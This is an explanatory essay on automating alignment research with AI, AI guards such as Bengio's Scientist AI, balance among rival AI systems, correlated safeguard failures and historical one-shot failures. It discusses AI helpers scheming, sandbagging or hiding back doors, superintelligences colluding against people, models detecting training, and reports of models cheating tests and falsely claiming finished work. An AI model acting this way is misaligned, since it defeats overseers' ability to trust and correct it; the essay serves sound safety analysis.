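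In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to carry out the plan. Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team would develop a way to train the automated researcher on work that people find hard to judge, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and its internal causes. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

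In March 2025, Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* already referred to OpenAI's "old" superalignment team. But the team's aim of having AI do safety research was still central to safety work at some AI companies, and Carlsmith's essays from that spring are the most thorough defence of it.

### Carlsmith's case for trying

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the second, AI systems that people can use safely help make the next ones safe. If only the first loop benefits from AI labour, a small number of human researchers will have to keep up with a huge number of much faster AI systems. Carlsmith expects this to end in disaster unless alignment turns out to be easy or developers greatly restrain AI development. He doubts that they would do so for long, so he sees rejecting AI labour as giving up the most powerful and most dangerous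 tool available.

The best time to use this labour would be what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but people's precautions still prevent them from overpowering humanity. A deployment then would therefore not be a critical try. Carlsmith isn't sure that a sweet spot exists, or that developers would stay in it long enough to benefit. After it, people would depend on AI systems choosing not to take over.

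A month later Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explained why he would first aim for an AI that can do alignment research. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an aligned AI researcher of human ability, so aiming for the researcher first doesn't rule out any path to success. It may also help people succeed where they would fail alone. He expects that any AI system capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as the best people. If so, somebody will probably have such a system for at least a while before control is lost. The difficulty is getting it to use that ability as intended, and telling whether it has.

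People can judge a piece of work by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. To assess a textbook on string theory, a reader can follow the physics or ask who wrote and reviewed the book. Most judgements combine the two. A police investigator may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect could hardly have invented it, but the same alibi would be very weak evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence.

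To judge the work itself, researchers can use scalable oversight, a family of methods that help weaker supervisors, human or AI, evaluate the work of stronger AI systems. They might split a hard question into easier ones, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that these methods can bridge every gap in ability. He doubts, for example, that a large team of casual online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating the issues for them. But an AI that helps with safety research only has to match the best human experts, so the gap is much smaller than it would be with a superintelligence.

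Judging the process means understanding how an AI system will behave on work that nobody can check. Suppose researchers can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They can train a system on the first level, see whether it does well on the second, and use the result as evidence about the third. They can also study the system's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. Carlsmith thinks such studies of behaviour could be extremely powerful, unless the system deliberately manipulates the results.

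### Research that people can check

How well people can evaluate research depends on the field. Carlsmith thinks evaluation is easiest where researchers are trying to improve a number, as they often are in work on AI capabilities. In physics or biology, researchers have to interpret experiments, which is harder, but those sciences have still progressed through new data and mathematical proof. He has much less confidence in conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the future, where the main way to check an argument is to think about it. People have argued about such subjects for centuries with little agreement.

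Alignment research includes all these kinds of work. Much of it is experimental, and the experiments are in some ways unusually easy because researchers can look inside a model and repeat a test at computer speed. Other parts are conceptual, such as working out how an AI system could become dangerous or judging whether mixed evidence shows that a system is safe enough to deploy.

Carlsmith's central claim is that people can automate the experimental work first and use it to help automate the rest. AIs could run enormous numbers of experiments on evaluation methods. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to reproduce those results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them. To test speculation about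 the future, they could train a model only on older data and have it predict what happened afterwards.

He thinks this isn't circular, because people can build a system that is good at physics without doing much physics themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build the helper mainly through the kind of experimental work they already do. But he accepts that any argument for its safety would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of the risk.

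The experiments he proposes would show whether an evaluation method works on questions whose answers are already known. To rely on the method for alignment, people would also have to judge that the open questions there are similar enough to the ones used in the tests. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* raises this difficulty for theories of how AI minds work. AI systems may well produce a theory that fits the experiments, but the commenter does not know whether people could tell if it was subtly wrong. But the commenter also says it seems hard to build a small theory that makes many correct predictions and still contains a dangerous error.

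### Trusting the helper

The plan seems to need a trustworthy AI system before anyone knows how to make one. Leahy and colleagues (2024), quoted by Carlsmith, call this an "ordering error". They write that people need alignment to use AI safely and effectively, but the plan relies on unaligned AI systems to provide it. On this view, somebody first has to make radical progress on alignment without AI help. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further in early 2024. They thought people should not attempt technical alignment at all until they had found ways to make people smarter.

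Carlsmith argues that people do not have to trust the helper in every respect. In the sweet spot, it could not overpower them even if it tried, and they could check much of its experimental work without relying on its motives. What they learned could then justify trusting it with more. The plan is therefore less circular than Leahy and colleagues suggest, but only while the helper's abilities stay within those limits.

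AI systems that can help with alignment research may not stay safe to rely on for long, because the knowledge that makes them useful could also help them deceive. Understanding how researchers detect hidden aims, for example, would help a system hide its own. In 2026 Yudkowsky compared relying on such a system to raising an enemy's child to give military advice. By the time the child understands war well enough to be worth consulting, he can also see how bad advice would help the other side. His loyalty at ten, when he had no chance to betray anyone, is weak evidence of what he will do then.

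The comparison with a child leaves out some of the researchers' advantages. Parents can't copy a child, make him repeat the same day a thousand times or look inside his head for signs of treachery, but researchers can do roughly these things with a model. The comparison also assumes that the child has another side to serve. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and he expected the first capable helpers to resemble them if they arrived soon. He also pointed out that a system could work on short, limited tasks without any long-term goal of its own.

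If the AI helpers would scheme by default, Carlsmith hopes researchers could detect or prevent it. If they can't, they might still get useful work out of systems they suspect by checking every result and blocking other ways the systems could do harm. He finds this option frightening and would use it only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming. Ordinary scientific review has not had to withstand much deliberate sabotage. A scheming system could also hold back its best ideas, and a reviewer who sees only sound but mediocre work may be unable to tell that the system could have done better.

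### Why capabilities may come first

AI systems may learn to make AI more capable before they learn to make it safe. When a training run fails, the developers usually find out, lose some money and try again, but they may not discover an error in a safety argument until the system has caused a catastrophe. Faster feedback makes capabilities research easier to evaluate and automate. Leike saw this danger in his original proposal, since most experimental alignment work resembles ordinary machine learning research and AI systems would probably begin to automate both at about the same time.

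Suppose AI systems make every part of research almost instantaneous except the judgements that only people can make. If, to use invented figures, those judgements take up 2% of the work in capabilities research and 20% in alignment research, capabilities research can go up to 50 times as fast but alignment research only up to 5 times, however many AI researchers the company runs. People could raise the limit on alignment research by relying more on the AI systems' own judgement, but they would have to trust the systems before establishing that they can be trusted.

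Carlsmith takes some comfort that poor evaluation slows capabilities research too. Models already cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without doing the work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to stop this. Solutions they develop for their own products, or for medicine and biology, might also help with alignment. But companies may find them only after most of the rapid progress has happened, and perhaps only with much more powerful systems that are more likely to scheme. He also worries that developers will not devote enough time, staff and computing power to the safety work, even if AI systems can do it. For both reasons, he still wants developers to slow down.

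### A convincing mistake without a liar

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that even if the helpers are not scheming, the plan could end with people deploying a dangerously misaligned AI and believing they had good evidence that it was safe.

In one scenario, Agent 0 and its human colleagues study Agent 1, then Agent 1 helps them study Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which uses the evidence to estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 95% of the agents judged 95% likely to be safe really are safe. If the assessment is good enough, the new agent goes into service and helps to assess its own successor. A mistake in one round can therefore put a misaligned agent in charge of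 much of the evidence for the next.

The danger comes from what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. They distinguish these from easy fuzzy tasks, such as spotting a bus in a photograph, where people may struggle to state the criteria but rarely get the answer wrong. Writing the code for an experiment has clear criteria, but deciding what the experiment implies about a more capable agent does not, because nobody can safely give that agent the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal.

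Alignment researchers can't count on correcting their errors of judgement as other scientists have, because they may discover a mistake only when a deployed AI causes a catastrophe. Physicists could safely be wrong about the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. Most of them believed in it in the nineteenth century, until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to give it up.

Human researchers make the same kinds of mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so it tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the others. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. The quantity of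 work would put reviewers under pressure to read quickly, and some arguments about superintelligence may be too strange for people to follow. If agents also invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that tries to score well on it.

Current systems already produce a lot of bad work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. The figures show that agents sometimes present bad work as good, but they don't measure how often a careful reviewer would miss it, and the argument depends on that rate.

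An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. If ten papers each provide some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, and their errors are unrelated, the combined evidence is strong. But if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of why language models behave as they do, they may all mislead in the same direction. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share assumptions, and human reviewers have their own common biases. Many papers can also become unreliable at once, without warning, if they assumed that an agent could not influence its own training and a new agent learns to do so.

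### What a hundred reviews are worth

A small example shows how much a shared blind spot matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a safety assessment contains a fatal flaw. The AI reviewers who examine it never raise a false alarm, but they all come from the same model, so they all miss the same 10% of flaws. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching any other flaw, independently of the other reviewers.

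If there is a flaw, a single reviewer misses it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The probability that *n* reviewers all miss it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>, which never falls below 0.1. If each reviewer were just as accurate but their mistakes were independent, the probability would be 0.55<sup>*n*</sup>, which soon becomes tiny. The table gives the chance that the assessment is still fatally flawed after every reviewer has approved it.

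| Reviews, all favourable | Independent reviewers | Reviewers with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

The hundred reviews with a shared blind spot reduce the risk slightly less than four independent reviews would, and the last ninety add almost nothing. One reviewer of a different kind, who caught half the flaws the others can't see, would reduce the remaining risk from 2.4% to about 1.2%.

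Anyone who mistook the hundred reviews for independent ones would conclude that the assessment was almost certainly sound, when the real risk of a flaw was about one in forty. In practice, nobody would know the size of the blind spot either, because measuring how often reviewers disagree is easy but doesn't reveal flaws that all of them miss. Training the research agents to satisfy these reviewers would make the flaws they can detect rarer without reducing the others.

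### Possible remedies

People could reduce the problem by relying on a few decisive studies instead of many. But if an agent chooses the studies, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do fuzzy tasks reliably, and they see two main ways to teach this.

Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that has learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might be good at designing better ones. But it might have learned only to predict those tests, including their faults. Without a way to grade the harder task, nobody can measure directly whether the skill has carried over. The same problem limits Carlsmith's suggestion of testing on difficulty levels one and two to learn about level three. Bowkis and colleagues think a detailed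 theory of how models generalise would help, but nobody has one yet.

The other approach is scalable oversight. Breaking a fuzzy task into smaller questions helps if people judge those questions more accurately than the whole task, though some of the questions will be fuzzy too. Combining the answers is also difficult. Existing methods mostly combine them in a simple way, as if they were steps in a proof. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and combining them without accounting for this could lead to the hundred-reviewer mistake even if every answer is right.

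Most of the proposed research uses problems whose answers somebody already knows. Researchers could give non-experts a task that experts can grade and see which oversight methods help the non-experts most. They could give agents the notes and code from a finished project that was not in the agents' training data, and compare how agents and people continue it. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Agents could also condense a large collection into a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about, although a condensed version of mistaken research could preserve its mistakes.

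These experiments would show much more clearly where and how often reviewers miss errors, but only on problems that somebody can solve. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate the likelihood of the failure they describe, and they write that solving the problems they identify would make automated alignment research more trustworthy. Their argument is a reason to distrust a favourable assessment when its evidence comes from a common source, but it leaves open whether people could produce a better assessment without AI.

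### Opposition to handing over at all

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has an objection that would remain even if all the research succeeded. He thinks many people in the industry quietly assume that humans will give up their leading place in the world to AI. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay OpenAI published as his personal view, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than any person. Human managers would only slow the company down, so competition would push them to give up control. If this happened throughout the economy, people might benefit enormously from machines that cared about them, or they might gradually lose the power to influence events. Ball opposes humans losing their leading place in either case.

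His remedies are less clear. He adapted the essay from a lecture of 22 October 2026. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical report on that lecture, says he wants developers to stop creating the kinds of AI system that could cause such problems. He would reportedly limit information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, relying on agreements and incentives to avoid driving development underground. The Salient objects that this could create a government-protected monopoly.

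The blogger Scott Alexander defends the opposite view in *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes people who want AI to replace humanity from people who think that putting aligned AI systems in control might serve human interests best, and he finds the second view plausible. Would-be tyrants now need the cooperation of workers and soldiers. If AI replaces both, a president or a handful of officials could seize power without anyone's help, so keeping people in charge of AI also has dangers. His argument depends on the AI systems being aligned, which the research plan is supposed to establish.

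AI companies deny that they intend to hand over control. Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that some decisions should be surrendered to superintelligent systems. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" to such systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Leike also disavows the consensus Ball describes. Mowshowitz believes that company leaders dislike the idea, but he thinks they have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

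Carlsmith points out that automating alignment research does not have to lead to a handover, because people could review the AI's results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, however, people give up primary responsibility for the research once AI agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks. Competition could make this happen sooner, because a company that waits for its staff to understand every safety argument will fall behind one that does not. The safety organisation Apollo Research wants the government to obtain reports on how much of this work AI companies have already automated.

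## The argument over AI systems that watch or restrain other AI systems

Companies already use AI agents that nobody has shown to be aligned, and they will probably use much more capable ones before alignment research is complete. Some proposals therefore use AI to limit the harm a misaligned system could do, through a trustworthy guard, a balance among many AI systems, or better defences for computers, infrastructure and public health.

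### A guard without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants AI agents to be watched by a different kind of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. They describe an agent as having intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world, and they would keep the intelligence but restrict the goals and the ways of acting. One part of the system would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

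The Scientist AI would differ from today's leading models mainly in its training. Developers train today's models to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think that imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding approval encourages models to please or deceive people. The Scientist AI would learn from the same writing, but if a web page claimed that a drug cures migraine, it would record only that somebody wrote this. It would then consider possible explanations, such as that the drug works or that the author sells it. Nobody would reward the system for what happened after it gave an answer, and it would start afresh with every question, with no memory for carrying a plan forward.

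To act as a guard, the system would first work out the plausible meanings of a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would break the rule under at least one of those meanings. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the guard would block the action, and a simpler, more limited system might take over.

The guard also has to decide how much weight to give unlikely theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied the mathematics of this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), looking for theories that are pessimistic but still plausible given the data. In an invented example, a guard considers three theories about an action. The first is 90% likely to be true and implies a 0.1% chance of harm. The second is 8% likely and implies a 5% chance, and the third is 2% likely and implies a 60% chance. The weighted average is about 1.7%,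 so a guard with a 2% threshold would allow the action. A more cautious guard that used the worst theory with a probability of at least 1% would put the chance of harm at 60% and block the action. But it would also block a lot of useful work, since there is nearly always some unlikely theory under which an action ends badly.

The proposal is attractive because people could use capable agents without having to trust them. Bengio and colleagues also expect the guard to become safer as it becomes more capable. Its training has a single best solution, which is the set of probabilities that the data and the guard's starting assumptions justify. More computing power should bring the guard closer to that solution.

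### Whether the guard would stay a guard

An AI that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on the answers. An election forecast, for example, might change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the prediction the system would make if nobody were going to see it. They also want the guard to refuse questions whose premises are practically impossible. Calculating the probability of an event given such a premise requires dividing by a number close to zero, so almost any answer would be consistent with the training, and a hidden goal could influence which one the system gave.

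The system might also adopt a theory of the world that contained hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues consider this unlikely because the training favours short theories. Adding ten bits of instructions to a theory would make it 1,024 times less probable at the outset, and a complicated plan would need many more than ten. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, are less sure because they think agency may emerge naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, in any sufficiently capable system. Even without goals, a superintelligent chatbot could cause a catastrophe if people misused it.

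Bengio's non-profit research organisation, LawZero, published a formal answer in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider harms that a predictor could bring about only by giving many false reassurances that fit together. They argue that very few possible predictors would do this, even among those that perform equally well in training, and that nothing in the training rewards the ones that would. Their main result has the form

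probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training performance, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share by accident. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. Those two values are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that *R* and *C* are small, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, which the team proposes to test by experiment.

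### What remains if the estimates are wrong

The formal case covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes. It compares the guard's answers with the best conclusions anyone could draw from the data, and those conclusions can be wrong. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even an honest guard will call it safe. This limit matters most with a superintelligence, which might propose things nobody has seen before. The case also deals only with harms that require many coordinated errors, though a single mistaken approval might be enough to cause an irreversible failure.

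Other parts of the design are unfinished. The step that turns raw text into records of who claimed what exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues leave for later work the questions of how to resist misleading queries and whether several predictors would remain safe when they interact.

When a guard wrongly approves an action, people have to rely on the agent's own good behaviour and any other defences. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, 100 of them dangerous. A guard that catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will let one dangerous action through and stop about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real, which will tempt the operators to make the guard less sensitive. The guard has still been extremely useful if people can repair the damage from the action it missed, but catching the other 99 hardly matters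 if they can't.

A favourable forecast can make an agent more confident in a bad plan. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a test of a different guard in which an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it had met all the conditions for acting, and went ahead.

In an interview quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio also said it was "really important that the guardrail AI be at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. Somebody would therefore have to train a system as capable as the leading agents with a method nobody has yet used at that scale. Even then, Bengio and colleagues are unsure that a guard could guarantee safety if the agent hid its goals. They suspect stronger guarantees would require restricting how developers build the agent, and suggest starting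 with an agent made from a Scientist AI. They also accept that people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one, which would bring back the problem the guard was meant to avoid.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has so far produced mainly theory and early experiments. One experiment listed among its research tested whether language models could detect disturbances that researchers introduced into their internal activity. The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All of them could easily tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use them to recognise that it is in training. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on a system behaving the same way in training and in use.

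According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and its managers had not decided what the final product would be. The 2025 proposal included a similar short-term plan to adapt existing language models to estimate risk. Such a guardrail would be quicker to build but would lose part of the Scientist AI's claimed advantage, because a model trained to imitate people may have picked up the drives that the Scientist AI is supposed to lack.

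The organisation has since gained much larger resources. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power for training and evaluating the system's core components. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have promised C$300 million, which will help pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a very favourable article from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody outside LawZero can measure how many dangerous actions its guard would miss.

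### Many AI systems in balance

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, expects many people and organisations to have powerful AI systems. He argues that well-resourced good systems would defeat bad ones, much as the police deal with criminals. On this view, safety does not depend on one especially trustworthy AI guard.

A rogue AI would start at a serious disadvantage because it would have to get computers, electricity and money without attracting attention, while companies and governments already have them and can use them openly. Defenders could also warn one another, so an attack that worked once might not work again. Spreading capable AI widely would avoid giving any one company or government control of the only system strong enough to protect everyone else.

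This argument assumes that most of the powerful systems are good. Suppose there are ten, each with a 20% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the probability that more than half of the systems are misaligned is about 0.6%. But if all ten come from similar data and training methods, they may be aligned or misaligned together, and the probability could be as high as 20%. The number of systems is therefore a poor measure of how safe people are unless the systems differ in ways that affect their goals.

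Yudkowsky objects that the systems might do better by making a deal with each other. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that superintelligences with different goals would probably cooperate and leave humanity out. They might be able to trust each other by reasoning about each other's code. People could not do this reliably, so they could neither join the bargain nor check what the systems had agreed.

A hypothetical case shows why two superintelligences might collude against people. Suppose each controls 35% of the world's resources and people control the other 30%. If the two systems fight, each has an even chance of winning everything, but the war destroys 40% of it, so each can expect to end up with 30%. If they keep the peace and leave people alone, each keeps 35%. If they agree to take the people's share and split it evenly, each has 50%. Colluding is the best choice for both unless each would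 lose more than 15% of the world's resources in taking that share.

A system that cared about people would lose from the deal, so Yudkowsky's objection is most serious for plans that rely only on rivalry between systems with different goals. LeCun's position requires at least some of the strongest systems to be good, and someone would still have to solve enough of the alignment problem to build them.

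Rival systems may also fail to reach an agreement. To trust a promise based on code, a system would have to know that the code it examined was the code running, and that it understood what the code would do. Less capable systems may find this as hard as people do, so rivalry could protect people for a while even if it eventually failed. The length of that period matters because the systems might spend it helping with alignment research.

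In his 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky mocks the hope that enemies will "cancel each other out" by imagining a French official before the Second World War who proposes getting Russia to invade Germany. The real history is even less encouraging, because it shows that enemies can cooperate and that a balance of power can return too late to help those it was supposed to protect. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, which were bitter enemies, agreed to divide Poland between them. The war that began when Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 did a great deal to defeat Germany, but by then Poland had lost its independence and France had fallen.

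### Repairing weaknesses before an attacker finds them

Besides repairing software and screening orders for dangerous genetic material, AI could help people find machines that nobody should be able to control over the internet, detect disease outbreaks earlier and design vaccines faster. These defenses would also help against people who had copied an AI model and removed its safeguards.

The usual objection is that defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker can choose a single target. If a defender divides its effort equally among 100 separate targets and the attacker concentrates on one, the defender needs 100 times the attacker's resources to match it at that target. Defence takes far fewer resources when one repair protects many targets. A company that corrects an error in a widely used program can send the same correction to every user instead of dividing its effort among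 them. The correction helps only if users install it, and if 1% of a million machines go without it, an attacker still has 10,000 to choose from.

The number of weaknesses also matters. Suppose the attacker can find 10% of the weaknesses in a system, and the chance of finding one does not depend on whether the defender has already found and repaired it. The table gives the probability that the attacker finds at least one weakness the defender has not repaired.

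| Weaknesses at the start | Defender repairs 90% | Defender repairs 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Repairing 90% of the weaknesses provides little protection if there were a thousand to begin with, because a hundred remain. Cutting the original number tenfold helps about as much as cutting the share that the defender misses tenfold. Replacing a complicated old program with a simpler one may therefore be better than continuing to search the old one for errors.

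The defender's prospects improve if both sides have similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same weaknesses. The advantage goes to whoever searches first, which can be the defender, since a software company can examine its own program before releasing it. But a superintelligent attacker might find kinds of weakness that the defender's AI could not recognise, however many copies the defender ran.

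Defenders also have to trust the repairs. Bengio and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent asked to help build a safer AI could hide a back door in the code that people can't detect. An agent repairing other software could do the same, so somebody has to check its repairs before users install them.

Much of the world is harder to repair than software. Engineers may have to visit each power station or water plant, and replacing old equipment can take years. In biology, screening orders at 99 suppliers of genetic material does little good if an attacker can buy from the hundredth. Better ventilation avoids this problem because it can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, so nobody has to guess which one an attacker will choose.

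An attacker might also deceive the people who run a well-protected system. An operator could require three people to approve every dangerous action. If an attacker had an independent 20% chance of persuading each of them, it would persuade all three only 0.8% of the time. But the three might share a manager, a source of information or a mistaken belief, and then a single lie could persuade them all.

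### Safeguards that fail together

The same difficulty, called correlated failure, arises whenever people combine safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If one cause can defeat all three, they may fail together in up to 10% of cases, and at that rate the second and third safeguards add no protection.

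A rare shared cause of failure is enough to remove most of the benefit of combining safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time overall, and in 1% of cases something defeats all three at once. If their other failures are independent, all three fail together in about 1.1% of cases, roughly eleven times as often as they would with no shared cause. Safeguards can also fail together less often than independent ones would, if each tends to work when the others fail.

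Dung and Mai looked for such patterns among seven techniques for making AI systems safe. In the most familiar one, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the model for the answers they prefer. In the second, another AI supplies the ratings by following written rules. Weak-to-strong training uses the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Debate before a human judge and iterated amplification are both forms of scalable oversight. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains them on the combined result. The last two techniques are representation engineering, which changes patterns inside a model that researchers have linked to concepts such as honesty, and the Scientist AI.

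Dung and Mai then asked which of seven conditions might defeat each technique. Most of the conditions, such as deception early in training and collusion between AI systems, appear in the arguments above. One comes from an experiment in which models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to misbehave in many unrelated ways. In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique, and "unclear" means Dung and Mai were undecided or gave differing assessments.

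| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Very high or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Misbehaviour after narrow training | Judging no easier than doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
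| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | unclear | unclear | no | no | yes |

The three cheapest methods of training from feedback share almost all their weaknesses, because they use much the same training process and all assume that judging a piece of work is easier than doing it. A company that used all three would have far less protection than it would get from three methods with different weaknesses.

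Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a deceptive system, while representation engineering does not depend on honest debaters or a capable human judge. But they consider both techniques vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, in which a system behaves well in training but differently elsewhere. It is also unclear whether either technique would be enough on its own where the other failed, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

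These are theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, so the table is a better guide to where safeguards might fail together than to how often they would. A technique with two weaknesses could be less reliable than one with five if the conditions that make it fail are more likely to occur. Dung and Mai also left out methods that monitor a system after training, although they think these could be valuable because they work so differently.

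Most worryingly, the last column shows that six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, which would matter greatly in a first critical try. In theory the Scientist AI avoids this weakness, but Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. A company that adopted one could fall behind its competitors, so they think publicly funded projects are more likely to develop it.

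## Failures and repairs in other technologies

People have lost spacecraft, a reactor and a war through mistakes they could not undo, but they have also repaired machines that nobody could physically reach. Yudkowsky draws on this history to argue that people would get only one try at superintelligence. Engineers and investigators who worked on some of the same cases left accounts that differ from his in ways that affect the argument.

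To repair a failure, someone must survive with working tools, a way to get a correction to the fault, such as a radio link or a road, and enough time to find and correct it. Repair is also much easier if no intelligent opponent is trying to stop them.

### Three failures without a second try

By 1982 the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years and its batteries were wearing out. Engineers sent it a new charging routine on 19 November, according to Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission. NASA gives the date as 11 November. The routine overwrote the part of the lander's memory that kept its main antenna pointing at Earth, and controllers lost contact with the lander. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the antenna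 as pointing at an orbiter, but controllers had switched off Viking 1's orbiter two years earlier.

The lander carried two radio receivers, but one had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. Engineers knew this left little margin. In January 1982 they had loaded a fallback program that would make the lander transmit unprompted after about two months without a command. The program guarded against the loss of the second receiver, but it used the same antenna, so a pointing error could defeat it too. Staff also checked each set of commands before sending it, which would catch a typing mistake but not a correctly typed command that overwrote the wrong part of memory.

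The attempt to rescue Viking Lander 1 lasted four months. Engineers used an old simulation to estimate where the antenna was pointing, and found that it would face Earth only by luck, on particular days. They wrote software that let a tracking station send 30 commands every 20 minutes, because loading them by hand took two minutes each. None of this produced a signal. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that the lander was probably lost for good, though the laboratory would listen once more in May for its automatic transmission. The engineers had skill, equipment and time, and nobody opposed them, but they no longer had a working communication link to the lander.

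Yudkowsky presents Mars Observer, a probe that disappeared in August 1993, as a mission that failed despite NASA's serious preparation. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), however, criticised inadequate testing of some systems and of the spacecraft as a whole, though it considered the spacecraft generally well designed.

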